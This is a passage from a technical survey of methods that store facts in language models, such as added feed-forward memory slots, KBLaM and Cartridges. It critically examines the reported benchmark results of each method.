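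Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, keep the rank fixed by merging the hypernetwork's internal vectors before it converts them into an adapter. They found that adapters generated for different documents are much more alike than trained ones, which are nearly perpendicular to each other. Merging the internal vectors consistently worked better than merging the finished adapter weights for both Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE.

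## Adding memory slots to the feed-forward layer

A LoRA on the feed-forward matrices changes what the existing memory slots respond to and what they add. Another approach is to leave those slots alone and append new ones, which makes the layer's output

FF′(*h*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + Σ *w*′ⱼ*v*′ⱼ

where the first sum covers the old slots and the second covers the new ones. For a given hidden state, the new slots leave the old sum unchanged, so they act like a small adapter running in parallel with the layer. The designs differ mainly in where the new keys and values come from and in what stops them from activating on unrelated text.

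### The Neural Knowledge Bank

The Neural Knowledge Bank grew out of research on knowledge neurons, and Damai Dai led both projects. In *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) added 3,072 slots to the last layer of T5-base's decoder, the half of the model that generates the output. This doubled the layer's slots. Each key and each value has 768 numbers, so the bank adds 2 × 3,072 × 768, or about 4.7 million, parameters to T5-base's 220 million.

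Filling and using the bank takes four steps:

1. For each question in a dataset, a search tool finds the three most relevant Wikipedia documents.
2. A program marks the names and dates in these documents.
3. The training program hides one marked name or date at a time and trains the bank to restore it, with T5's own weights frozen.
4. The researchers fine-tune the whole model, including the bank, on the dataset's training questions.

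Steps 2 and 3 are called salient span masking. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", a model can restore "was" from grammar alone, but it needs the fact to restore "Warsaw". Roberts and colleagues had used the same task to train all of T5's weights.

The table gives exact-match scores for closed-book question answering. HEAD-QA consists of healthcare questions that were originally multiple choice.

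| Model | Parameters trained on the Wikipedia text | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | HEAD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | none | 26.3 | 29.9 | 3.7 |
| T5-base with the bank | 5 million | 27.4 | 31.1 | 11.0 |
| T5-base with the bank, all weights trained | 225 million | 26.9 | 31.9 | 11.0 |
| T5-large | none | 28.5 | 31.5 | 5.0 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise the average over the three datasets, where the bank scored 23.2 and T5-large, with 770 million parameters, scored 21.7. HEAD-QA accounts for the entire lead, since T5-large averaged 30.0 on the other two datasets and the bank 29.3. HEAD-QA has only 436 validation questions, and the bank raised the number of correct answers there from 16 to 48. It gained about 33 correct answers on Natural Questions and about 20 on WebQuestions. Each result is the best validation score from a single random seed, so a second run might not reproduce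 the two smaller gains.

The choice of training text made the task easier. The researchers trained a separate bank for each dataset on documents retrieved for that dataset's questions, and they don't say that they excluded the validation questions. Each bank therefore needed to store only facts close to the ones tested, far fewer than a whole field contains.

The comparison with training all the weights is fairer because both versions learned from the same text. Training the 4.7 million new parameters on that text worked about as well as training all 225 million. The experiment had no control with an untrained bank, but adding an untrained K-Adapter barely changed RoBERTa's scores, so extra parameters alone probably don't explain the gain on HEAD-QA.

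To check for forgetting, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the models on summarisation and on translation from English into German and Romanian. T5-base scored 30.1, 30.5 and 28.2 on the three tasks, and so did the version with the bank. The version with all its weights trained on the Wikipedia text scored 24.9, 25.9 and 25.1. The bank therefore doesn't stop the model from learning other tasks. The test doesn't show how the bank affects a model that gets no further training, since fine-tuning could have taught the model to ignore it.

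### Reading and editing the bank

After fine-tuning on WebQuestions, the researchers projected 100 of the bank's values onto the vocabulary. For 85 of them, the top word was a name, date or other entity, such as "Norway" or "1974". They also took 100 keys and read the five questions that activated each one most. For 78 keys, at least two of the five had something in common. Questions about the language of Egypt activated one key, and questions about which schools famous people had attended activated another.

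These shares are much higher than those for ordinary slots, but they don't show that each slot holds a fact. Training rewarded the bank only for producing names and dates, so its values should favour them. The bank is also in the last layer, where projection onto the vocabulary is most reliable. A slot that adds "Harvard" in response to questions about schools would supply a likely answer without storing a fact about any particular person.

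The researchers also edited answers directly. For each question, they found the slot with the highest weight and changed its value:

*v* ← *v* + *λ*(*e*_target − *e*_original)

Here *e*_target and *e*_original are the output vectors of the new and old answers. If the slot's weight is *w*, the new answer's score rises relative to the old one's by *wλ*‖*e*_target − *e*_original‖², ignoring the rescaling T5 applies before it scores the vocabulary. If *w* is 2, *λ* is 0.07 and the squared distance between the two vectors is 50, the relative score rises by 7, which multiplies the odds of the new answer over the old one by *e*⁷, or about 1,100.

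They tried this on 67 questions that the model had answered incorrectly, and checked five other questions after each edit.

| *λ* | Intended answers changed, out of 67 | Other answers changed, out of 335 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 6 |
| 0.07 | 66 | 9 |
| 0.09 | 67 | 16 |

At *λ* = 0.07, the edit changed 98.5% of the intended answers and 2.7% of the others. In the last layer, editing any slot with a positive weight will make the new word the top prediction if *λ* is large enough. So, as with the similar edits to BERT's knowledge neurons, this success doesn't show that the slot stored the old answer.

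Dai and colleagues did not test reworded questions or questions about similar subjects, both of which ROME's evaluation included. Some of the reference answers were also wrong. For example, one published correction changes the answer to "What places make up New England?" from "Maine" to "Europe".

### Slots made from retrieved text

In Kformer, the new slots last for only one question. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Kformer*, retrieved texts for each question and turned each text into a slot. If *t*ⱼ is the average of the input vectors of the tokens in text *j*, then in each chosen layer

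*k*ⱼ = *W*ₖ*t*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ = *W*ᵥ*t*ⱼ

FF′(*h*) = FF(*h*) + Σ *f*(*h*·*k*ⱼ)*v*ⱼ

Fine-tuning learns a separate *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ for each layer. The texts stay outside the model, so a user can replace them without retraining.

Averaging discards word order, so "the virus causes the fever" and "the fever causes the virus" produce the same slot. It also compresses a whole passage into 768 numbers, which can convey the topic but probably not a precise detail such as a dosage. However, Kformer can use more passages than would fit in the input. On medical questions, its accuracy peaked at 20 passages, while the input had room for only about ten.

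The Kformer paper tests its method on MedQA, a set of four-option questions from US medical licensing exams. The table compares Kformer with two other ways of giving RoBERTa-base the retrieved texts.

| Method | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| No texts | 31.28% | 27.41% |
| Texts added to the input | 31.76% | 29.77% |
| Texts as extra keys and values in attention | 31.70% | 27.37% |
| Kformer | 33.02% | 30.01% |

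*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MedQA, gives the size of the test set as 1,273 questions. Kformer's score of 30.01% and the simpler method's 29.77% then correspond to 382 and 379 correct answers, a difference of three questions. Yao and colleagues list 12,723 test questions, which would make the 0.24-point lead worth about 30 questions, but that is the size of the whole English dataset.

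Its lead over the attention version is more convincing, at about 34 questions. But every method in the table scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best system that Jin and colleagues tested in 2020 had already reached 36.7%.

Kformer also raised test accuracy on Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations, from 69.26% to 71.10% with RoBERTa-base and from 77.12% to 78.68% with RoBERTa-large. On the development set, Kformer beat the attention version by 0.7 points with each model.

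The next table shows the effect of placing the slots in different layers of RoBERTa-base, which has 12.

| Layers with added slots | Social IQA, development | MedQA, development | MedQA, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.26% | 31.28% | 27.41% |
| 1–3 | 72.51% | 31.68% | 29.30% |
| 4–6 | 72.15% | 31.21% | 27.72% |
| 7–9 | 72.10% | 34.04% | 30.32% |
| 10–12 | 72.82% | 33.02% | 30.01% |
| All | 72.56% | 32.31% | 28.27% |

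Yao and colleagues recommend adding slots to the top three layers. Layers 7–9 did slightly better than the top three on MedQA, but on Social IQA they did slightly worse than no added slots. The best and worst rows for Social IQA differ by only 14 questions, so the table can't reliably rank the layers. Adding slots to every layer was worse than adding them to the top three in all three columns, which suggests that more slots don't necessarily help.

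### Several corrections in one slot

Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, used permanent slots to correct facts that T5 had wrong. Their system, CaliNet, first looks for errors by comparing a true statement with contradictory ones:

score = *P*(object | subject, true relation) / average *P*(object | subject, contradictory relation)

A score below 1 counts as an error. The score can expose correct answers that come only from names occurring together. For example, T5 ranked "Hindu" first both for the religion that the philosopher Adi Shankara was affiliated with and for the religion he was against, giving a score of 0.98. But the test depends on well-chosen contradictions. For native languages, one of the templates meant to be contradictory was "[X] is teaching [Y]", which can easily be true of a native speaker.

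CaliNet adds its slots to T5's last decoder layer and trains them on several wordings of each fact, with the rest of the model frozen. The researchers then tested it on other wordings. Before the slots were added, T5-base gave the exact answer to fewer than 1% of the prompts. The table shows the results after training.

| Added slots | 100 facts | 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.16% | 17.63% |
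| 64 | 81.65% | 50.87% |
| 256 | 82.91% | 71.18% |
| 1,024 | 82.91% | 72.92% |
| 3,072 | 83.54% | 73.12% |

If the share of correct prompts roughly matches the share of facts learned, 16 slots held about 72 facts and 64 slots held about 500. That is between four and eight facts per slot, which is consistent with mathematical work on spreading facts over many slots. Adding slots beyond 256 made little difference for 1,000 facts, so capacity was no longer the main limit. Training all of T5's weights reached only 78.15%, which suggests that part of the remaining difficulty was applying learned facts to new wordings.

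The corrections helped much less when T5 had to answer ordinary questions. Dong and colleagues took questions that a fine-tuned T5 had answered incorrectly, collected triples that mentioned an entity in them, and trained CaliNet on those triples. After fine-tuning again, the model answered 6.78% of the selected TriviaQA questions correctly, or 55 of 811. On WebQuestions it answered 10.77%. (The paper gives the number of selected WebQuestions as 81, but the percentage fits 14 out of 130.)

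Even these gains are doubtful, because the starting score on the selected questions was zero by design. Any new training run would probably get a few of them right by chance and get a few others wrong that were previously right. Accuracy on the other questions fell slightly, and overall scores rose only from 29.94% to 30.06% on WebQuestions and from 21.63% to 21.70% on TriviaQA. The triples may also have contributed to the weak results, since a triple can mention an entity in the question without containing the answer.

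### One slot for each mistake

*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced T-Patcher, which corrects mistakes one at a time, as an operator might do with a model already in use. It adds one slot to the last feed-forward layer for each wrong token. If *q* is the hidden state entering that layer, the slot adds *f*(*q*·*k* + *b*)*v* to the output, where the bias *b* makes the slot easier or harder to activate.

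Training the slot combines three losses:

- The edit loss is the usual loss on the correct answer.
- The activation loss, exp(−(*q*ₑ·*k* + *b*)), is small when the slot responds strongly to *q*ₑ, the hidden state at the mistake.
- The memory loss penalises the slot's strongest responses to 40,000 hidden states saved from other inputs.

The memory loss is essential for preserving the model's existing accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested the method on BART-base (139 million parameters), fine-tuned to answer questions from zsRE. After about 140 corrections, the model kept 99.6% of its original test accuracy with the memory loss and 15.4% without it. Without this loss, a slot added to the last layer activates on almost every input, and no later layer can cancel the effect.

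The table shows a longer run, in which the editors corrected the same model thousands of times. SERA is an editor that keeps its corrections in a separate memory. The last column is relative to the model's original accuracy of 23.1%.

| Method | Reworded questions answered correctly | Earlier corrections kept | Test accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on other changes | 69% | 14% | 97.4% |
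| SERA | 90% | 97% | 69.4% |
| T-Patcher | 81% | 97% | 94.8% |

The original model would have made 2,766 mistakes on the same questions, but T-Patcher made only 2,308 edits because some slots fixed related mistakes before they occurred. The added slots made the model 4.5% larger, which works out to roughly 4,000 slots, and the model keeps growing as long as corrections continue. Huang and colleagues suggest occasionally fine-tuning the original model on the accumulated corrections and then deleting the slots. CaliNet needs far fewer slots per fact, but T-Patcher can add a correction without retraining earlier slots.

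Both systems worked best near the end of the decoder. T-Patcher failed in the bottom two decoder layers, and the share of reworded questions it answered correctly rose from 74% in the third layer to 81% in the last. We can infer little from these results about where to put slots in a GPT model, for which the editing experiments favoured early and middle layers. T5 and BART read the question in a separate encoder and their decoders process only the answer, so a slot in the decoder can't add a fact to the subject's hidden state at any depth.

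### Slots for dialogue and for long texts

In *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) added slots to the top three layers of GPT-2. The slots are meant to make the chatbot accurately repeat facts from a relevant passage it receives with each message, so they don't need to store those facts. The method, called K-DIAL, trains the slots only on the names and other entities in the replies, then freezes them and fine-tunes GPT-2 on the dialogues.

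They also applied three earlier methods to GPT-2 Medium. The table gives scores on Q², an automatic measure that generates questions from a reply and checks whether the passage supports the same answers. Wizard of Wikipedia covers general topics, and CMU_DoG covers films.

| Method | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU_DoG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 55.55 | 37.51 |
| K-Adapter | 60.36 | 39.26 |
| Kformer | 57.87 | 40.35 |
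| Neural Knowledge Bank | 58.88 | 36.86 |
| K-DIAL | 64.47 | 41.62 |

The Neural Knowledge Bank helped on one dataset and slightly hurt on the other, which gives no sign of a general benefit from adding slots. This doesn't directly test its ability to store facts, because the model was always given the passage. K-DIAL's score of 64.47 may be a misprint, since another table in the same paper gives 62.47 for the same model. In a human check of 100 replies per dataset from the larger GPT-2 Large, K-DIAL raised the share judged factually correct from 65% to 68% on one dataset and from 69% to 73% on the other.

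New slots can also store a text while the model is processing it. *Locas* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) copies keys from the model itself, because random keys would need many training steps to become useful. It averages each neuron's absolute activation over the current text, selects the most active neurons in each layer and copies both keys from each. Neurons have two keys in these models because the layers are gated. The new values start at zero, so the slots initially have no effect. Training then adjusts them to predict the text.

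On whole books, Locas predicted the text about as well as TempLoRA, which trains a LoRA during reading. Locas used 38% of TempLoRA's extra computation and either 17% or 25% of its added parameters (the paper gives both figures). Predicting a book's next words is a broader task than recalling facts from it, so this result mainly supports the choice of starting keys. Lu and colleagues also limit the length of each new vector and scale down the slots' combined output to protect the model's existing knowledge.

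### A second feed-forward block for new knowledge

*RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, August 2026) extends the idea from a few thousand slots to a full copy of every feed-forward layer. The original layer is the basic expert and the copy is the knowledge expert. In each layer, a small router computes softmax(*W*ᵣ*h*) and sends the token to whichever expert scores higher. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, so copying them makes the model much larger, but each token still passes through only one expert per layer.

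The knowledge expert is a gated layer, so each slot has two keys, *g*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ, and a value, *v*ᵢ. RING trains these parts at different times, so that learning to find facts doesn't overwrite them:

1. In the memorisation stage, the router sends every token to the knowledge expert, and training changes only *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ.
2. In fine-tuning, the model learns to write out a relevant passage from memory before it answers. Training changes only *g*ᵢ and the router.
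3. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for recalling the right passage and for answering correctly.

In some passes of the memorisation stage, tokens in the first half or quarter of a document can attend to everything after that part. The model therefore learns to predict early facts from later ones as well as the reverse. Replacing this attention pattern with ordinary attention lowered accuracy from 35.08% to 33.49%.

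To test RING on facts the base models couldn't know, Xu and colleagues collected about 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025 and translated them into English. The 10,000 test questions are about documents that appeared in the memorisation stage but not in the later stages. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, English | Qwen3-8B, Chinese | Qwen3-14B, English | Qwen3-14B, Chinese |
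|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.75 | 7.15 | 7.26 | 7.73 |
| LoRA | 21.37 | 22.12 | 22.70 | 26.37 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 26.92 | 27.06 | 28.78 | 31.83 |
| RING | 35.08 | 32.36 | 41.19 | 37.92 |
| Retrieval, one document | 33.83 | 35.28 | 31.80 | 33.26 |
| Retrieval, best three of ten | 39.51 | 41.05 | 38.26 | 39.82 |

RING clearly beat ordinary training on the same news. With Qwen3-8B in English, it led AtlasKV, the best of the other methods that use no search engine, by 2.62 points. Xu and colleagues report a lead of 3.23 points because they compare RING with SR-KI, which they name as the strongest of these methods, although AtlasKV scored higher in their own results. AtlasKV and SR-KI both store facts for the model to read by attention.

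The comparison with retrieval is less convincing. RING beat retrieval only in English with the larger model, partly because retrieval did worse with Qwen3-14B than with Qwen3-8B, which is odd because the larger model should be the more capable reader. RING had also been trained on more than 300,000 questions and answers, most of them about the same news, whereas the retrieval systems used the base model without further training.

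RING's speed advantage is also overstated. With Qwen3-8B in English, it produced its first token in 0.40 seconds, compared with 4.05 seconds for the best retrieval system. But this measure excludes the time RING then spends writing a passage of up to 256 tokens before giving the answer.

Most of RING's advantage over fine-tuning comes from learning to recall what it has stored. Without reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 28.41%, only slightly better than fine-tuning all the weights. With rewards for the answer but not for the recalled passage, accuracy was 32.17%. These results fit the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models store many facts they can't readily recall. The Neural Knowledge Bank's only comparable training was fine-tuning on a dataset's questions.

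The separate expert also reduced forgetting. When the researchers added news in stages, from 20,000 to 100,000 documents, the fully fine-tuned model fell from about 27% to 12%, while RING stayed above 30%. But RING needs more training for every update, and the passages it writes from memory can be wrong, so they aren't reliable citations. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) keeps changeable facts in an explicit memory outside the trained networks, so a fact that a user adds takes effect immediately.

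## Stores of facts that the model reads by attention

*Mixture-of-Memories* gives each added fact its own entry, and several earlier systems work similarly. Each entry has a key that identifies a fact or document and a value that holds its content, and most of these systems read the entries by attention. The model learns to read the store during training, and users can change the facts afterwards without retraining it.

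### A key for the subject and relation

Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, started from a BERT-like model that had learned a vector for each of a million entities from Wikipedia text. They added a memory of 1.54 million Wikidata triples. To answer "Where was Charles Darwin born?", the system takes five steps:

1. It adds a blank to the end of the question and converts the hidden state at the blank into a query.
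2. It compares the query with a key for every pair of subject and relation. The key for (Charles Darwin, born in) is *W*[*s*; *r*], where [*s*; *r*] joins the two vectors and *W* is a learned matrix.
3. It takes the best-matching key and averages the vectors of the objects stored with it, using attention weights. The result is *f*.
4. It mixes *f* with *c*, the prediction it would make without the store: *q* = *λc* + (1 − *λ*)*f*.
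5. It answers with the entity whose vector has the largest dot product with *q*.

The weight *λ* is the probability that the model gives to a "null" entry, which means that no stored fact applies. If *λ* is 0.1, nine-tenths of *q* comes from the store.

The system correctly answered 63.3% of the trivia questions in FreebaseQA, compared with 53.4% for the same model without the fact memory. On WebQuestionsSP, the scores were 56.1% and 46.3%. But three-quarters of the test answers in FreebaseQA were also answers to training questions, so a model could do well by remembering common answers. Verga and colleagues therefore removed the overlapping training questions. In a stricter test, they also removed the relevant facts from the store, along with any pretraining text that mentioned a question's subject and its answer together. They then put the facts back without further training.

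| Model and available facts | FreebaseQA | WebQuestionsSP |
|---|---|---|
| No fact memory, relevant text removed | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| Fact memory, relevant text and facts removed | 38.7 | 32.3 |
| The same, with the facts put back | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Fact memory, nothing removed from pretraining | 56.5 | 40.7 |

Restoring the facts recovered about half of the loss on FreebaseQA and four-fifths on WebQuestionsSP. However, another table in the paper gives 48.0 and 39.2 as the scores with the facts removed, so one of the tables is probably mislabelled.

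Overwriting facts was harder than restoring them. The researchers replaced every answer in the FreebaseQA test with a plausible alternative, such as another entity of the same kind, and changed the store to match. The system gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. Unlike the restored facts, the new ones contradicted what was in the model's weights, and step 4 mixes information from the store and the weights. Verga and colleagues left deletion as an open problem, because removing an entry from the store doesn't remove the fact from the weights.

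### Documents in place of a feed-forward layer

PlugLM stores passages of text, so it doesn't need a knowledge graph. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Decouple knowledge from parameters for plug-and-play language modeling*, replaced the feed-forward layer in the last layer of a BERT-sized model with a memory of passages. The model condenses each passage into one vector, then uses two learned matrices to turn that vector into a key and a value. For each input, the model finds the five passages whose keys best match the text as a whole, and each token attends to those five values. Kformer builds its keys and values in much the same way, but adds them to the existing feed-forward layer.

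PlugLM learned to use this memory during pretraining, with Wikipedia as the store. The researchers then changed the store to suit biomedicine, computer science, news or reviews, and fine-tuned the model on two tasks in each field. The table gives the average change in F1 compared with the same model before adaptation.

| Adaptation | Average change | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining of an ordinary BERT | +1.40 | 47.7 hours |
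| PlugLM, passages from the field added | +3.28 | 0.16 hours |
| PlugLM, Wikipedia replaced by passages from the field | +3.95 | 0.16 hours |
| PlugLM, passages from an unrelated field added | −0.18 | not reported |

In the last row, which serves as a control, unrelated passages gave PlugLM no benefit, so the content of the store evidently mattered. In ERNIE and K-BERT, by contrast, random facts had often worked as well as matched ones. But PlugLM's tasks were mostly classification, such as deciding why one paper cites another, so they don't show whether correcting a passage would correct the corresponding answer.

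The memory can't do everything that feed-forward layers do. On a sentence-similarity test, PlugLM scored 89.20 with only the last feed-forward layer replaced and 86.82 with all of them replaced, while an ordinary BERT scored 88.64. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the lower layers need their own weights for simpler features of language. Searching the memory also made the model about 2.5 times slower.

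### KBLaM

KBLaM, from Microsoft Research, attaches a store of triples to a generative model that has already finished pretraining. Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLaM*, used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Each triple has a name, a property and a value, such as (Samosa Sage, description, a philosopher pondering the meaning of life). A separate, pretrained sentence encoder *f* turns it into two vectors:

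*k* = *f*("The description of Samosa Sage") and *v* = *f*("a philosopher pondering the meaning of life")

For each layer of Llama, two learned matrices project these vectors to the size of that layer's keys and values, so a triple takes up the same space as one token of text, however long its description is.

In each attention layer, every token of the question attends to the earlier tokens and to all the triples. If *sₘ* is its score for triple *m* and *wᵢ* its score for token *i*, the output is

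[Σ exp(*sₘ*)*vₘ* + Σ exp(*wᵢ*)*vᵢ*] / [Σ exp(*sₘ*) + Σ exp(*wᵢ*)]

where the first sum in each bracket covers the triples and the second covers the tokens. Triples don't attend to each other. To change a fact, a user therefore encodes the new triple and replaces one key and value in each layer, and nothing else needs recomputing. The order of the triples doesn't matter either.

Training adjusts only the projections and an extra query matrix in each layer, which starts as a copy of Llama's query matrix. Wang and colleagues trained these on questions about 120,000 invented triples, with 10 to 100 in the store at a time. The triples could be invented because the aim was to learn a mapping from the encoder's vectors to Llama's. Training took one or two days on a single GPU.

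#### The cost of 10,000 triples

Suppose each triple takes 20 tokens to write out and the question takes another 20. A prompt with 10,000 triples and the question then has 200,020 tokens. Each token attends to itself and all earlier ones, so one attention head in one layer computes about 200,020²/2, or 20 billion, scores. In KBLaM, only the question's 20 tokens attend, each to the 10,000 triples, itself and the earlier question tokens, so one head in one layer computes about 200,000 scores.

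| Method | Scores per head and layer | Stored keys per head and layer |
|---|---|---|
| Triples in the prompt | 20 billion | 200,020 |
| Triples in a prompt processed in advance | 4 million | 200,020 |
| KBLaM | 200,000 | 10,020 |

Doubling the number of triples roughly quadruples the first figure but only doubles KBLaM's. The 100,000-fold difference applies only if the model rereads the whole prompt for every question. Saving the prompt's keys and values for reuse reduces the difference to 20-fold, the number of tokens per triple, but changing one triple then means recomputing the keys and values for everything after it. The prompt would also be far too long for this version of Llama, which accepts about 8,000 tokens. In the experiments, the comparison with prompts stopped at 200 triples because the GPU ran out of memory.

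Another problem with a large store is that thousands of irrelevant triples can take most of the attention away from the question. At inference, KBLaM therefore adds log(100/*M*) to the score of every triple, where *M* is the number of triples. With 10,000 triples, this multiplies each exp(*sₘ*) by 0.01. The adjustment keeps attention on the question, but it also lowers the score of the triple that holds the answer. Suppose that exp(*s*) is 500 for the right triple and 1 for each of the others, and that the question's tokens add up to 100. With 100 triples, the right one receives 500/699, or 72%, of the attention. With 10,000, it receives 5/205, or about 2%. To keep the same share, the right triple needs a higher unadjusted score as the store grows.

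#### Accuracy, refusals and exact wording

Wang and colleagues checked which triple received the most attention in layer 15 of Llama's 32 layers. On invented triples, it was usually the right one, even with a large store. BM25, a standard keyword search, ranked the right triple first slightly more often, but the two methods were about equally likely to have it in their top five. KBLaM did better than BM25 when the question used a different name from the store, such as "Euler's Building" for "Euler's Edifice". On triples from the emails of the energy company Enron, which looked quite unlike the training data, KBLaM found the right triple less often and fell further behind BM25 as the store grew.

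Answer quality followed the same pattern. On invented triples, KBLaM's answers were about as good as those from a prompt containing the triples. Its answers on the Enron triples were worse, but still better than Llama's answers without any triples.

The researchers also trained KBLaM to decline questions that no triple could answer. They tested it on sets of 100 questions, each including 20 with no answer in the store. As the store grew, KBLaM still declined about the same share of these 20, but it also declined more of the questions it could have answered. Llama with the triples in its prompt had this problem at smaller store sizes. The comparison somewhat favours KBLaM, because it was trained to decline questions and Llama was only instructed to.

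KBLaM's main weakness is that its answers may keep a fact's meaning but change its wording, because it compresses each triple's value into one vector. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable for descriptions and purposes, which are all they tested, but a problem for names and numbers. This is a serious limit, since most facts in this field have a name or number as their object. The experiments also don't test corrections, because the invented triples didn't contradict anything Llama had learned in pretraining. *TokenMem* lists KBLaM as having no training or evaluation on conflicting facts.

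Two successors keep the triples but change how the model searches them. *AtlasKV* (2025) replaces the *M* in KBLaM's complexity with a constant times the cube root of *M*. For a billion triples, the cube root is 1,000. *SR-KI* (2025) trains the attention scores directly, although Wang and colleagues had warned that this might do more harm than good. SR-KI scored slightly below AtlasKV in Xu and colleagues' tests on recent news.

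### A trained cache for a whole collection

When a model reads a prompt, it saves every token's keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The simplest way to turn this cache into a store of facts is to run the model once on a list of fact sentences, save the cache and load it before each question, as *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes. This needs no training, but the cache grows with the text because it has an entry for every token.

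*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a much smaller cache for each collection of text. A cartridge has *p* keys and *p* values in every layer, with *p* between 128 and 8,192 in the experiments. Training starts from the cache of the collection's first *p* tokens, and the model stays frozen. The model generates questions and answers about short parts of the collection, and context distillation trains the cartridge on them. These generated conversations are needed because a cartridge trained only to predict the original text could recite it almost perfectly but was poor at answering other kinds of questions.

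On average across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of having the text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. One cartridge stored a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a Llama model that can read only 128,000 tokens at once. With this cartridge, the model translated from Kalamang about as well as it did with a 60,000-token version of the textbook that people had edited down for the task.

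Cartridges also did less damage to unrelated knowledge than LoRA. As the researchers increased the size of a LoRA trained on the same material from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. For cartridges of up to 0.96 GB, it fell only to 54.3%. A likely reason is that a cartridge leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can give it little attention when a question is about something else.

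The disadvantage of a cartridge is that you can't update a single fact by overwriting one entry, because training spreads the collection over all the keys and values. Eyuboglu and colleagues took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs to make a new cartridge.

Giving each document its own cartridge would make replacement easier if a model could read several cartridges at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that two cartridges worked well together without further training, but larger numbers don't. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained a cartridge for each of 20 patient records and asked questions with five options. Accuracy was 73.6% with only the right cartridge loaded and 26.0% with all 20, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Training the cartridges together raised accuracy with all 20 loaded to 77.8%, but then a new document's cartridge can't be prepared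 entirely on its own.

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, found that loading eight separately trained cartridges into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered accuracy by 26 points. About half of this loss occurred because each cartridge included its own start-of-text marker, while the model normally receives only one. Removing the extra markers reduced the loss to 12.5 points.

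Shepard also updated one cartridge repeatedly as new documents arrived. Training on the new documents alone took little compute, but after thirteen updates the cartridge was no better than one that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the old training data prevented this and took about half as much compute as training from scratch. The test could detect only differences of ten points or more, so smaller losses are possible.

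A third option is to leave the saved memory alone and put corrections in the prompt. On questions that combined two facts, the model used a single realistic correction about a third of the time, and under a tenth of the time when there were 512 corrections. It used a correction more than nine times in ten if the correction named the question it answered, but it adopted false corrections almost as readily. Anyone who can write to such a store can therefore largely control the answers.

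### Storing the answer as tokens

KBLaM loses exact names because it stores them as compressed vectors. Two systems from 2026 avoid this by storing the answer's tokens, and both look up the fact before the model starts to answer.

Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, added a memory for personal facts to a frozen Qwen3-4B. Small networks extract facts from a user's statements, such as "My husband Mark is a doctor", and file them by entity and relation. When the user asks a question, other networks work out which entity and relation it concerns, and the system looks up the answer. It then adds one key and value to attention in layer 35 of 36. For an answer token *t*, the value is

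*v* = *α*‖*h*‖*e*ₜ/‖*e*ₜ‖

where *e*ₜ is the token's row in the output matrix, ‖*h*‖ is the length of the hidden state and *α* sets the strength. This vector points in the direction that raises the token's score, so it works for any word in the vocabulary. Wind first tried training a network to produce the values. It reproduced all 68 training facts but none of the eight test facts, while the rows of the output matrix worked for seven of the eight. The system adds the value only for the first word of the answer, because otherwise the model repeated the word endlessly.

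Wind tested the system on 132 cases written for the purpose. It correctly answered 94.4% of the 54 easy cases, 45.2% of the 42 medium ones and 19.4% of the 36 hard ones, which included filler words and unstated subjects. It correctly answered none of the 16 cases with several subjects or several objects in one sentence. Most extraction errors came from the network that identifies relations, which scored 100% on its 200 training examples but got the relation right for only 47.3% of the facts in the test. The system can store only single-token answers, so it cannot store "New York". Wind did not compare it with other systems.

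*Mixture-of-Memories* puts its store after the last layer instead of in attention. A frozen model and two trained modules first produce a combined prediction. For each question, the system also finds the most similar stored question, using both learned vectors and shared words. A small classifier then decides whether to trust the stored answer. If it does, the probability of each token becomes

0.2 × (combined prediction) + 0.8 × (1 for the stored answer's next token, 0 for all others)

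The stored token always has a probability of at least 0.8, so the system copies the answer exactly.

In the main test, the average score on five question sets rose from 32.1 to 37.1 for Mistral-7B and from 33.2 to 36.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The store contained questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets, so some of the gain may come from test questions that resemble training questions. Verga and colleagues had removed such overlaps for this reason.

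A second test is more relevant to editing. The researchers chose 200 questions that each model answered incorrectly and wrote the correct answers into an empty store. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama and 99.5% for Mistral. Of 400 answers that should have stayed the same, only one changed, with the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* going from 2017 to "May 11, 2018". But the test repeated the stored questions word for word, so it doesn't show whether the system can answer a reworded question or combine the fact with another.

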